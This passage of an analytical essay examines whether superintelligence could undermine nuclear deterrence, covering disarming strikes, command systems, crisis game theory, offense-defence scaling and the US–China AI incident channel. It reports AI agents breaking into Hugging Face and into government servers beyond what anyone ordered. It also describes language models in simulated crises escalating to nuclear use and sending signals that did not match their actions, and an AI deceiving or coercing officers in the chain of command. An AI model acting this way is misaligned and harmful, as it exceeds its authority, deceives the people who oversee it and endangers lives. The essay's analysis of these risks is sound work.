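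An 18 percent chance of retaliation may still be enough to deter an attack. The government in the earlier example, which valued a conquest at 10 and its own cities at 1,000, would not attack if that chance were above 1 percent. To get the risk below 1 percent, it would need a 99.995 percent chance of destroying each launcher. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes optimists who think, for similar reasons, that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. Their argument is weaker when the attacker has more to gain. If the same government valued permanent safety from all rivals at 500, it would have reason to attack once its chance of destroying each launcher reached about 99.7 percent. A single surviving missile would also do much less damage than two hundred, so the government would have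 less to fear from retaliation.

Like the earlier figures for ten submarines, these assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, launchers may use the same radios, take orders from the same headquarters, and hide according to the same manual. An enemy that learned to recognise the radio signal might find all 200 at once. In the extreme case, in which the attacker finds either every launcher or none, a 99 percent chance of destroying each one is also a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, compared with 13 percent under independence.

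A weakness shared by every launcher can make a nuclear force vulnerable even when it looks extremely safe. An attacker with an even chance of destroying each of 200 independent launchers has practically no chance of destroying them all. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the attacker has secretly broken the code used to report their positions, the chance of losing all of them is about 5 percent, and doubling the number of launchers would not reduce it. A superintelligence should excel at looking for such weaknesses, because the task involves research rather than construction.

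A state can reduce the risk that one flaw exposes its whole nuclear force by owning different kinds of weapon. Suppose it has submarines, mobile missiles and bombers, and for each kind there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy has found a flaw exposing every weapon of that kind. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that the enemy has found all three is one in a thousand. This is better protection than a thousand identical submarines would give, but it fails if all three kinds depend on one command network.

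Shared faults can also protect the defender. An attack on 200 launchers would depend on the attacker's own satellites, software and chain of command, and a single error in the targeting software might spare all 200. The attacker therefore can't assume that each failure would spare only a few launchers.

### Stopping the weapons on their way

If some launchers survived, the attacker could still try to intercept what they fired. The superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues say AI might make possible include a missile defence that removes a rival's ability to strike back. Fearon thinks the physics and engineering of a perfect defence are even harder than those of a disarming first strike, because the other side has so many ways of getting round it. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, as can warheads that travel part of the way in orbit, and cheap decoys could accompany both.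 A retaliating state worried that a superintelligence might hijack its missiles in flight could program them before launch and never contact them again, though it then couldn't call them off.

A state can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon argues that if traffickers can bring large quantities of drugs into a country that tries hard to stop them, a state might be able to smuggle in a small nuclear device, or release an underwater vehicle from a merchant ship near a port. He adds that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields there.

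Russia already has a programme of this kind. In November 2015 Russian television briefly showed a supposedly secret slide about a nuclear-powered underwater drone called Status-6, now better known as Poseidon. According to Geist and Lohn, most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The slide listed a range of up to 10,000 kilometres and a speed of up to 185 kilometres an hour. The drone would carry an enormous warhead to the American coast, beneath any missile defence. Geist and Lohn see it as a response to Russian worries about American missile defences and counterforce. Fearon takes it as support for the claim that states respond to a better defence by finding another way to deliver their weapons.

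These alternatives are themselves dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could be discovered in peacetime, and the discovery might start the war the bomb was meant to prevent. A hidden bomb also deters only those who suspect it exists, but announcing it gives other states a reason to search for it. A perfect defence is implausible because bombs could be smuggled, but states that relied on smuggling would be less safe than states that relied on submarines.

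A missile defence also doesn't have to be perfect if it comes after a first strike. Suppose a state has 200 launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher and a 90 percent chance of intercepting each warhead that the surviving launchers fire. The defence cuts each launcher's chance of hitting back from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, which raises the chance that nothing gets through from 13 percent to 82 percent. Neither the strike nor the defence is good enough alone. Fearon considers the two separately, and his case against each is stronger than his case against the combination.

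The defender can respond by putting more warheads on every missile. With ten on each and the same interception rate, the chance that nothing gets through falls to about 27 percent. This would preserve retaliation but make the arsenal larger and more threatening.

### Cutting off the order to fire

Even if a state's nuclear weapons survive an attack, it can't retaliate if nobody can order their use. Nuclear command, control and communications is the system that detects an attack, carries the decision and passes on the order. The American system has more than 250 separate parts on land, at sea, in the air and in space, according to the Modern War Institute, so an attacker could interfere with it in many places. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that hides the attacker's intentions behind elaborate deceptions. It might insert false pictures into a satellite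 feed, or imitate the voice and face of someone in the chain of command.

Fearon's first answer is the *air gap*, which means keeping a computer physically separate from outside networks. Nuclear systems already have air gaps to some degree, and states could make them stricter. Submarines and mobile launchers still need to receive signals, but he thinks strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect these. He also argues that an attack on communications would disable the weapons only temporarily. The attacker would have to follow it quickly with physical strikes or the overthrow of the government, and would still have to find the launchers.

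Some codes are safe from any amount of intelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, imagine Alice and Bob exchanging messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment and change to stronger encryption. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a list of truly random numbers that is as long as the message, that only they have and that they use only once.

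A one-time pad works by shifting each letter of the message by the next number on the list. If the message is WAIT, the result might be QXJB. But another list would have turned FIRE into QXJB, and every list was equally likely. The letters therefore give AIvan no information about which of the two words Alice sent, however intelligent it is and even if it tries every possible key.

A one-time pad keeps a message secret, but it cannot stop an enemy from jamming the signal or destroying the transmitter. It also does not prove who sent the message, so the sender needs an authentication code as well. Nor does it help if someone impersonating the president has persuaded a real officer to encrypt a false order. Air gaps don't protect against this kind of manipulation either. Fearon considers a superintelligence that can brainwash or extort the people who run the system, and admits that he isn't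 sure what anyone could do about it. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful, because persuasion may fail and the target may report the attempt. They suggest requiring several people to authorise an action, or dividing a secret code among them. For nuclear command, these safeguards also make an authorised launch easier to block. Suppose a launch needs two officers, and a superintelligence has an independent 10 percent chance of corrupting each. It then has a 1 percent chance of corrupting both and causing an unauthorised launch, but a 19 percent chance of corrupting at least one, which is enough to block an authorised launch.

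Adding crews makes retaliation harder to block but an unauthorized launch more likely. With ten such pairs, each able to fire, an enemy has practically no chance of blocking all of them, but the chance that at least one fires without authority rises to almost 10 percent. A rival would rarely want to provoke a launch against itself, but a third state might want to start a war between the other two.

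A government that fears losing contact with its forces can also arrange for them to retaliate without a fresh order. Russia reportedly still has the semi-automatic Perimeter system, which the Soviet Union designed to pass launch authority downwards if an attack cut off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Such arrangements make attacking the command system much less attractive, but they leave less chance to catch a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983.

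### Limits on any intelligence

These countermeasures rest on Fearon's general claim that some things are impossible for any intelligence. No system will travel faster than light, and he doubts that physics and engineering allow a leak-proof shield over a large country. He also argues that randomisation limits what an enemy can predict. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, an enemy cannot know the result before the order goes out. The laws of physics might allow a perfect prediction of the toss, but the enemy would need measurements of the coin and the surrounding air that the enemy doesn't have.

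Moving missiles at random makes their locations hard to predict, but it is nearly worthless unless the moves are also concealed. A crew that moves its missile every night to one of 100 shelters, chosen by dice, has a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack on ten of them. If the enemy sees the truck arrive on camera, it knows which shelter to attack.

Complexity is the broadest of Fearon's limits. A disarming strike has to work the first time, and nobody can rehearse it in full. If it needed 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only about 37 percent. A planner could provide backups for many steps, but could not be sure of having thought of every way they might fail. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success, because there would be no real cases on which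 to test its models.

Parts of the attack could still be tested. A navy can learn whether it can find enemy submarines by secretly following them for years, as the American navy did in the Cold War. It can fire missiles at a test range and try its interceptors against its own targets. But it can't practise doing everything at the same moment while the enemy reacts. Fearon's objection is therefore stronger against a claim that the attack would almost certainly succeed than against a claim that one state has gained a large advantage.

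Edward Geist goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). To find all of an enemy's launchers, an attacker needs sensor fusion, which means combining readings from many different sensors into one picture and deciding which readings come from the same object. According to Fearon's summary, Geist uses theoretical computer science to argue that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any possible computer, even a quantum one. The number of ways to match readings to objects grows extremely fast, and decoys can increase it further. Geist and Alvin Moon extended this approach in a 2025 RAND paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, which looks for fundamental limits in computational complexity and the laws of physics.

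Results about computational difficulty usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases of a problem, but computers often find good approximate answers to the cases that arise in practice. For example, a delivery company can't always compute the shortest route through a thousand towns, but it can easily find one that is nearly as short. An approximate answer may not be enough for an attacker, because a method that locates 198 of 200 launchers leaves two free to fire. Geist's argument is therefore stronger where the attacker must find every launcher than where a missile defence could intercept missiles from the few it missed.

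### Whether people can judge these limits

Critics doubt that people can judge these limits. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have powers traditionally attributed to gods. If so, humans who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas who wonder how humans could defeat them. Gorillas might think of strength and numbers, but not of a rifle. Similarly, a list of countermeasures covers only the attacks its author has thought of.

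Fearon calls this way of arguing "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. For every defence he proposes, someone can imagine a superintelligence that defeats it. If smuggled bombs could get round a missile shield, perhaps the superintelligence could detect every smuggler. He objects that once people assume a superintelligence can do anything physics allows, the possible threats are endless and no policy protects against them. The only rational course would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to build such a system first would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

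This is a good reason not to base policy on unlimited powers, but it isn't evidence that the powers are limited. A gorilla that couldn't plan for rifles would still be in danger from them. But greater intelligence doesn't make everything predictable. Humans can't predict what a gorilla will do tomorrow if it decides by a coin toss they can't observe. A defender's superintelligence might also discover ways of hiding that nobody has imagined.

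People understand some of these limits better than others. The security of a one-time pad is a mathematical result, and it holds against any intelligence as long as the key is random and stays secret. The claim that no sensor will ever find a quiet submarine in deep water is an engineering judgement, and it could turn out to be wrong, as Blackett's judgement about the hydrogen bomb did. Nuclear retaliation depends on both kinds of claim, because a perfectly encrypted order is useless if the enemy has already sunk the submarine meant to receive it.

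Governments will be no better placed than scholars to settle these questions, so the part of premise 2 about belief matters here. Geist and Lohn stress that a system for tracking launchers only needs to *look* capable to be destabilising. They add that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that already does. In another chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever the truth is. Fearon accepts that an improved chance of success could matter in an intense crisis, but he doubts that a leader would start a nuclear war in calm times because a machine reported better odds.

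### When both sides have superintelligence

Most of the frightening scenarios pit a superintelligence against ordinary human defenders. If several states had one, the defender's system would look for places to hide the weapons while the attacker's searched for them. The Modern War Institute expects AI to speed up the contest between hiders and finders without ending it, and thinks hiders might gain as much as finders. For instance, a fleet of underwater drones could imitate the sounds and movements of a missile submarine, and adjust the imitation whenever the enemy learned to tell the difference.

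Decoys can protect launchers from an enemy that sees every target but can't tell real from fake. If 200 launchers are mixed with 1,800 perfect copies, an attacker with 1,000 weapons can hit only half of the 2,000 targets, and about 100 real launchers will survive. But suppose the attacker's AI can rule out nine in ten of the copies without mistaking any real launcher for a copy. Only 380 targets remain, and the attacker has more than enough weapons to hit them all. The outcome depends less on how intelligent either side's system is overall than on whether the attacker's is better at spotting decoys than the defender's is at making them convincing.

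Even if two states have equally capable superintelligences, one may be able to deploy a new way of finding submarines before the other can deploy a countermeasure. A better way of analysing data from existing satellites could be in use within days, while a new class of submarine might take years to build. If a search method takes one year to put into service and the countermeasure takes three, the defender is exposed for two years. The defender could respond sooner by changing patrol routes or keeping radio silence. And a search method that needs thousands of new sensors on the seabed would be slow to deploy and hard to conceal.

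The defender also has to know about a new search method before it can respond, and the state that developed the method would have good reason to keep it secret. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, since a rival that steals the method learns how to defeat it. But the spies would have to succeed early enough for the defender to respond, and the other state would be using its superintelligence to catch them.

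A state with a short, secret lead may find it hard to exploit, because it can't be sure that it is ahead. The launchers it has found could be decoys, and its rival may have planted the evidence that its search method works. Fearon thinks that if each side may have penetrated the other's computers, neither can be confident that a complex operation will go as planned. He calls this a possible "mild force for peace", since whoever begins the operation takes the greater risk. The Modern War Institute agrees that uncertainty could weaken the temptation to strike first, but warns that it could also encourage arms races and more aggressive spying. Geist considers the consequences of a world dominated by deception "far from obvious".

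If two powers have comparable superintelligences and varied nuclear forces, it seems unlikely that either would gain a lasting ability to disarm the other, though temporary scares seem quite likely. Smaller nuclear states are in a worse position. Lieber and Press already saw a widening gap between strong countries, which can protect their weapons, and weak ones, which struggle to. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, a state with 20 launchers and no superintelligence would face an 82 percent chance of losing them all. Fearon thinks even such a state would have many ways to preserve some ability to retaliate. If he is wrong, it would need the protection of a stronger power, and a world of many nuclear states could shrink to a few blocs even if every leading power kept its own deterrent.

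## First-strike incentives in a crisis

A government that wants peace may still attack if it thinks its rival is about to. In a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both might be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same worry.

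### How much fear it takes

Suppose two states must each decide whether to wait or strike, without knowing the other's decision. The table gives one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the same.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | −100 |
| Strike | 6 | −80 |

Each state values peace at 10 and a successful attack at 6, so both prefer peace. But a state that waits while its rival strikes loses 100, whereas if both strike, each loses 80. If *p* is the chance that the rival strikes, waiting is worth 10 − 110*p* on average and striking is worth 6 − 86*p*. Striking is better once *p* is above one in six.

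A government can reach that figure without any evidence that its rival is hostile. For example, it might see a 10 percent chance that the rival will strike for reasons of its own, such as a false alarm. That is too low to justify an attack. But if the rival doesn't strike for such reasons, the government sees a further 10 percent chance that it will strike because it fears the government's preparations. The total chance of a strike is then 19 percent, so the government attacks, and the rival can reason the same way.

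Suppose both states can retaliate after any attack. A state that strikes a waiting rival loses 90, and each state loses 98 if both strike. Striking is then worth −90 − 8*p*, which beats waiting only if *p* is above 100/102, or about 98 percent. The fears that started a war in the first game would therefore not lead either state to strike.

Superintelligence could move a state from the second game towards the first by making a disarming strike look possible. If a government thinks there is some chance that its attack would completely disarm the rival, its expected payoffs are an average of those in the two games, weighted by that chance.

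| Believed chance of disarming the rival | Chance of enemy attack above which striking pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 20% |
| 100% | 17% |

Even a government that is 90 percent sure it can disarm its rival should wait unless it thinks the chance of being attacked is at least just under 50 percent. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes therefore help keep the peace even if they are only partly right. But these numbers depend on payoffs chosen for illustration, and a government that valued victory more would strike at a lower perceived risk of attack.

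Miles Brundage, in a chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. In this game, the incentive to strike first depends on what the strike would achieve. If the rival's own forces are safe, striking first saves the exposed state only two points, because the rival can still destroy it. The danger is much greater when both sides' weapons, or both sides' command systems, are exposed. A frightened government may not reason this way.

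Real governments also have options besides waiting or striking. They can send submarines to sea, move missiles out of their garrisons or put bombers in the air. These steps make their forces safer, but a rival may take them for preparations to attack.

### Telling attack from defence

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell the two apart.

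| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell them apart | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors | Arming causes alarm, but all can be safe at once |
| States can tell them apart | Aggressors give themselves away, but others must react quickly | Safest |

Robert Jervis used two measures of whether attack or defence has the advantage. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether a state does better with its existing forces by attacking or by waiting to be attacked. Relative cost matters most for arms races, and the value of going first matters most in a crisis.

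Under this scheme, missile submarines were reassuring in 1978. Their missiles could destroy cities in retaliation but weren't accurate enough to destroy silos reliably, so a state that bought them was probably not planning a first strike. An AI that searches software for flaws gives no such reassurance, because its owner could use it to repair the flaws or to break in. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the book by Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. This might work for a system that steers drones, but it would be less useful for a superintelligence, because a civilian one could also design weapons.

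Beliefs about who has the advantage may also be wrong. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites 1914, when many leaders thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. This belief helped to rush them into war, but the new technology favoured the defence, and four years of stalemate followed. The article describes a similar belief today, that AI rewards whoever strikes first.

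### Why more investment can help attackers first and defenders later

In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in several kinds of conflict, greater investment by both sides first favours attackers and later favours defenders.

A simple model of hacking shows how this can happen. A program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately. Each has the same chance *f* of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed, which has a probability of

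1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *f*))^10.

If each side finds 1 percent of the flaws, the attacker has about a 9 percent chance of getting in. If each finds half, the chance rises to 94 percent, because the attacker knows several flaws and the defender has probably missed at least one of them. If each finds 99 percent, the chance falls back to about 9 percent, because few unrepaired flaws remain.

So two superintelligences of equal ability might make computers much safer than they are now. But the defender has to find the flaws and also install the repairs, and hospitals and power stations often run old software for years. If the defender repairs only nine in ten of the flaws it finds, the attacker's chance in the last case is 68 percent instead of 9 percent. New software also brings new flaws, which could keep returning both sides to the earlier stage.

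Recent evidence suggests that attackers are gaining. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people across industry and government regard Mythos, an Anthropic model, as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases and banks. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Neither case shows that AI can break into an isolated nuclear command system, and defenders can also use such models to find flaws. These gains look like the first stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, but they don't show when, or whether, the second will begin.

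With biological weapons, the defender's advantage might come much later. An attacker needs one pathogen, while the defender has to detect it, make a vaccine or treatment, and get it to hundreds of millions of people. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Superintelligence could shorten the design stage only by days, so to help much it would have to speed up trials, manufacturing and distribution.

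The evidence that AI favours biological attackers is mostly forecasts. Brundage expects AI to make biological weapons much easier to develop, and Fearon worries more about small groups acquiring them than about war between great powers. A pathogen is also a poor weapon for a disarming strike because it takes days to make people ill, may spread back to the attacker's country, and does not reach a submarine crew already at sea. It is more useful to a state that wants to weaken a rival without being identified.

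### Attacks that are hard to trace

Deterrence requires the victim to know whom to punish. In his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a large missile or bombing attack would be obvious, but that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay hidden. A state that retaliates only when it is sure who attacked it may fail to deter such hidden attacks, even if it has many submarines.

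An investigation can take longer than a crisis. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and early press reports pointed to Iraq. In 2008 the FBI concluded that an American army scientist had sent the letters.

Suppose three states have superintelligences, and one of them suffers a cyberattack. Before examining the evidence, it considers the other two, B and C, equally likely to be responsible. It then finds traces that B leaves in 80 percent of its operations and that C fakes in 40 percent of its own. The chance that B did it is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two in three, so retaliating against B would carry a one in three chance of hitting the wrong country. If C learned to fake the traces in 80 percent of its operations, they would not help the victim tell which state attacked. Three powers are more dangerous than two in this respect, because each can try to set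 the other two against each other.

Two powers would still have other suspects to consider, including criminals and AI systems that nobody ordered to attack. Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that an OpenAI model's intrusion into Australian government servers raised the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. Even the owner of such a system may not know at first that it was responsible. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, the American government might have spent that week sincerely denying an attack that an American system had carried out.

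Undiscovered attacks are also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its computers. Both sides expect to win, the state because it thinks its forces work and the rival because it knows they don't. If the state discovers the intrusion during the crisis, it faces Jervis's problem, because the access a spy uses to read messages may also let an attacker block them.

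### Machine-speed decisions

A faster war leaves less time to find out whether an alarm is false. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. Boost-glide weapons, which use AI to help them manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes because defenders would detect them later. Leaders also tend to seize on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days, and then had time to reject them.

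In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn that faster decisions can start spirals of escalation. If one state's AI can plan and launch an operation in minutes, a rival that takes an hour to discuss its response may always respond too late. The rival then has a reason to let its own system act without approval, or with only the approval of a minister who has no time to understand the plan.

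A state with a secure second strike is under less pressure to act quickly. Because its submarines will survive, it can wait for the missiles to land, confirm that the attack was real and identify the attacker before it decides how to respond. Speed is most dangerous to a state whose weapons or leaders might not survive the first hour.

### Automated retaliation

Such a state might arrange its retaliation in advance. The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", entered service in the 1980s. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and communications with the high command failed, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting the order to fire. Soviet planners considered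 a version with no humans in it but rejected it.

Perimeter could calm a crisis as well as worsen one. A leader who received an uncertain warning of an attack could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it did nothing to deter an attack on the leadership.

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war. A 2024 American law calls for humans to remain involved in nuclear decisions. China reserves the authority to launch for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions. The article adds that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives.

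This is fairly convincing about a leader who can still decide, but less so about one who expects to be dead or cut off. An automatic system would let that leader decide in advance. The Soviet Union came close to building one, and Rendall and colleagues think automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state would be in this position if it saw its rival's superintelligence getting better at finding its leaders and jamming its radios.

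A fully automatic system would leave nobody to catch a false alarm. If three states each had one, and each system had a 0.1 percent chance a year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch within a century would be about 26 percent. The other systems, working as intended, could then turn that mistake into a general war.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In "AI Arms and Influence", a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how current AI models behave in such crises. He used three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The models acted as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next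 move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could promise restraint and then attack. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one model used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Most of this was limited battlefield use, and all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to surrender or make a concession, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

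The 95 percent figure is the share of games, not decisions, in which at least one of the two players used a nuclear weapon. With 21 games, statistical uncertainty alone would allow a true rate from about 76 to nearly 100 percent. The models played only one another, so the study by itself supports no comparison with people, although AI Frontiers accepts as accurate a newspaper headline that called the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war.

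The games also put no lives at risk, and a model that treats a crisis as a contest to win may be responding to how the researcher set up the game. AI Frontiers notes that there are no data from real nuclear wars on which to train a model. All three companies have since released more capable models, and a superintelligence might behave quite differently. The study is a good reason not to let the models it tested run a crisis, but it is weak evidence about what a government would do with a superintelligence that follows its orders, because the government would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

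### Whether better AI would reduce miscalculation

In her chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that advanced AI could make crises safer. She thinks states go to war by mistake mainly because they are uncertain about each other's abilities, intentions and limits. She attributes much of the danger of 1945 to 1962, with its crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, to this uncertainty. On her account, the worst period would be the approach to AGI, when states know that something powerful is coming but not how far the others have got. A quick and fairly open transition would shorten that period.

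Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to work out how a rival would interpret a blockade, for example, or whether sanctions would cause an unintended economic collapse. In Kreps's account, governments and companies would keep their own systems, rather than rely on a single one run by the United Nations, but would agree on common ways of testing them and presenting the results. Rivals could have different aims as long as they made similar forecasts of what would happen if one of them moved troops. In the game at the start of this section, such forecasts would lower each side's estimate of the chance that the other was about to strike.

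She considers the objection that a slow race might produce many secret systems that fall just short of AGI and fail unpredictably, and takes this as a further reason for speed with openness. She also considers that shared systems might spread the same false assumption to every government, or that a fact invented by a model might pass through several stages of a decision before anyone noticed. She answers that states could track computing power, audit hardware and monitor energy use, and that armed forces should practise with the systems early and agree on what to do when the systems fail. She admits that a state that lets others see its research could lose out to one that doesn't.

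Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety. He also disagrees with Kreps about timing. She assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage, writing in 2025, expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being both open and fast, but AI Frontiers expects states to hide what their military systems can do, so the first real test of one against another may come in a live confrontation.

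Pruet and colleagues point out that better information about a rival can encourage a state to attack, by showing that it would win. Suppose a government fears that its rival has a 99 percent chance of disarming it, and the true figure is 10 percent. An accurate forecast shared with both sides would calm them. If the true figure were 99 percent and the rival had underestimated it, an accurate forecast would make war more likely. Kreps's case is therefore much stronger if Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive.

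A controlled superintelligence would give its owner honest forecasts if the owner wanted them, but it would give a rival whatever forecasts suited the owner. Pruet and colleagues add that a system that plans further ahead can set traps by offering moves that look attractive and turn out badly only several steps later. A government that suspected its rival of seeing further ahead might refuse a fair compromise because it could not rule out a trap. This problem would be smaller if the two systems had similar ability, since each side could check the other's offers.

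### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have discussed a more modest remedy, an emergency line for AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that the idea came up at talks in California in 2023. When the two sides met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, but changed its mind in 2026 after Mythos alarmed both governments.

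The United States and China announced the channel in September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. The American text refers to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the channel covers existing systems. The governments also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), to speed up work on military crisis communications.

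The White House's announcement of the channel gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one told the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger.

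A working channel could reduce the fear that starts wars, but a denial alone would do little, because a government would say it hadn't meant to attack whether or not that was true. A warning sent before the victim noticed anything would be more convincing, because a deliberate attacker would lose the benefit of surprise by sending it. But a government can't give early warning of an incident it hasn't heard of, and OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack.

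By mid-November the channel was still a plan. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that the wider dialogue had begun, while the two countries were still establishing the channel. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also listed the channel among the aims of the talks planned for Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the United States had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before that meeting, and that China had objected.

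The two governments described the result differently. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In the Chinese account in the same report, Xi says only that the two countries should guard against security risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about them or when the two countries would negotiate them, and its account of his remarks did not mention the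 incident channel.

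## Arms races, growing leads and preventive war

Premise 3 of the argument against a lasting balance is that leads can grow fast enough to give a state that is falling behind a reason to attack early. The danger depends on how fast the lead grows and what the state would lose by attacking.

### How a small lead could widen

A state's lead can keep growing if whatever it is ahead in also helps it advance. This may happen in AI research once a state's systems pass Bostrom's "crossover", the point at which they do most of the work of improving themselves. It could then happen in industry, with robots building factories that make more robots and chips. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) guesses that after AGI the world's stock of machines and buildings might double about once a year.

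Suppose one state holds 40 percent of the world's power and doubles its power every year, while its rivals together hold the other 60 percent and increase theirs by 60 percent a year. The ratio of the state's power to its rivals' starts at two-thirds and rises by a factor of 2/1.6, or 1.25, every year. The state passes half of the world's total after about 22 months and holds 86 percent after ten years. Once it passes half, its rivals can no longer match it even if they all combine, as in the three-state model. If the state's power grew by 3 percent a year and its rivals' by 1.8 percent, the same ratio of growth rates, it would take about 35 years to pass half.

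The example simply assumes that the leader grows faster. When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, as they roughly have in recent history, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought argues that AGI could end this pattern, because a country could then turn its output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so the bigger economy would always grow faster. A simple formula for this is

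*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*),

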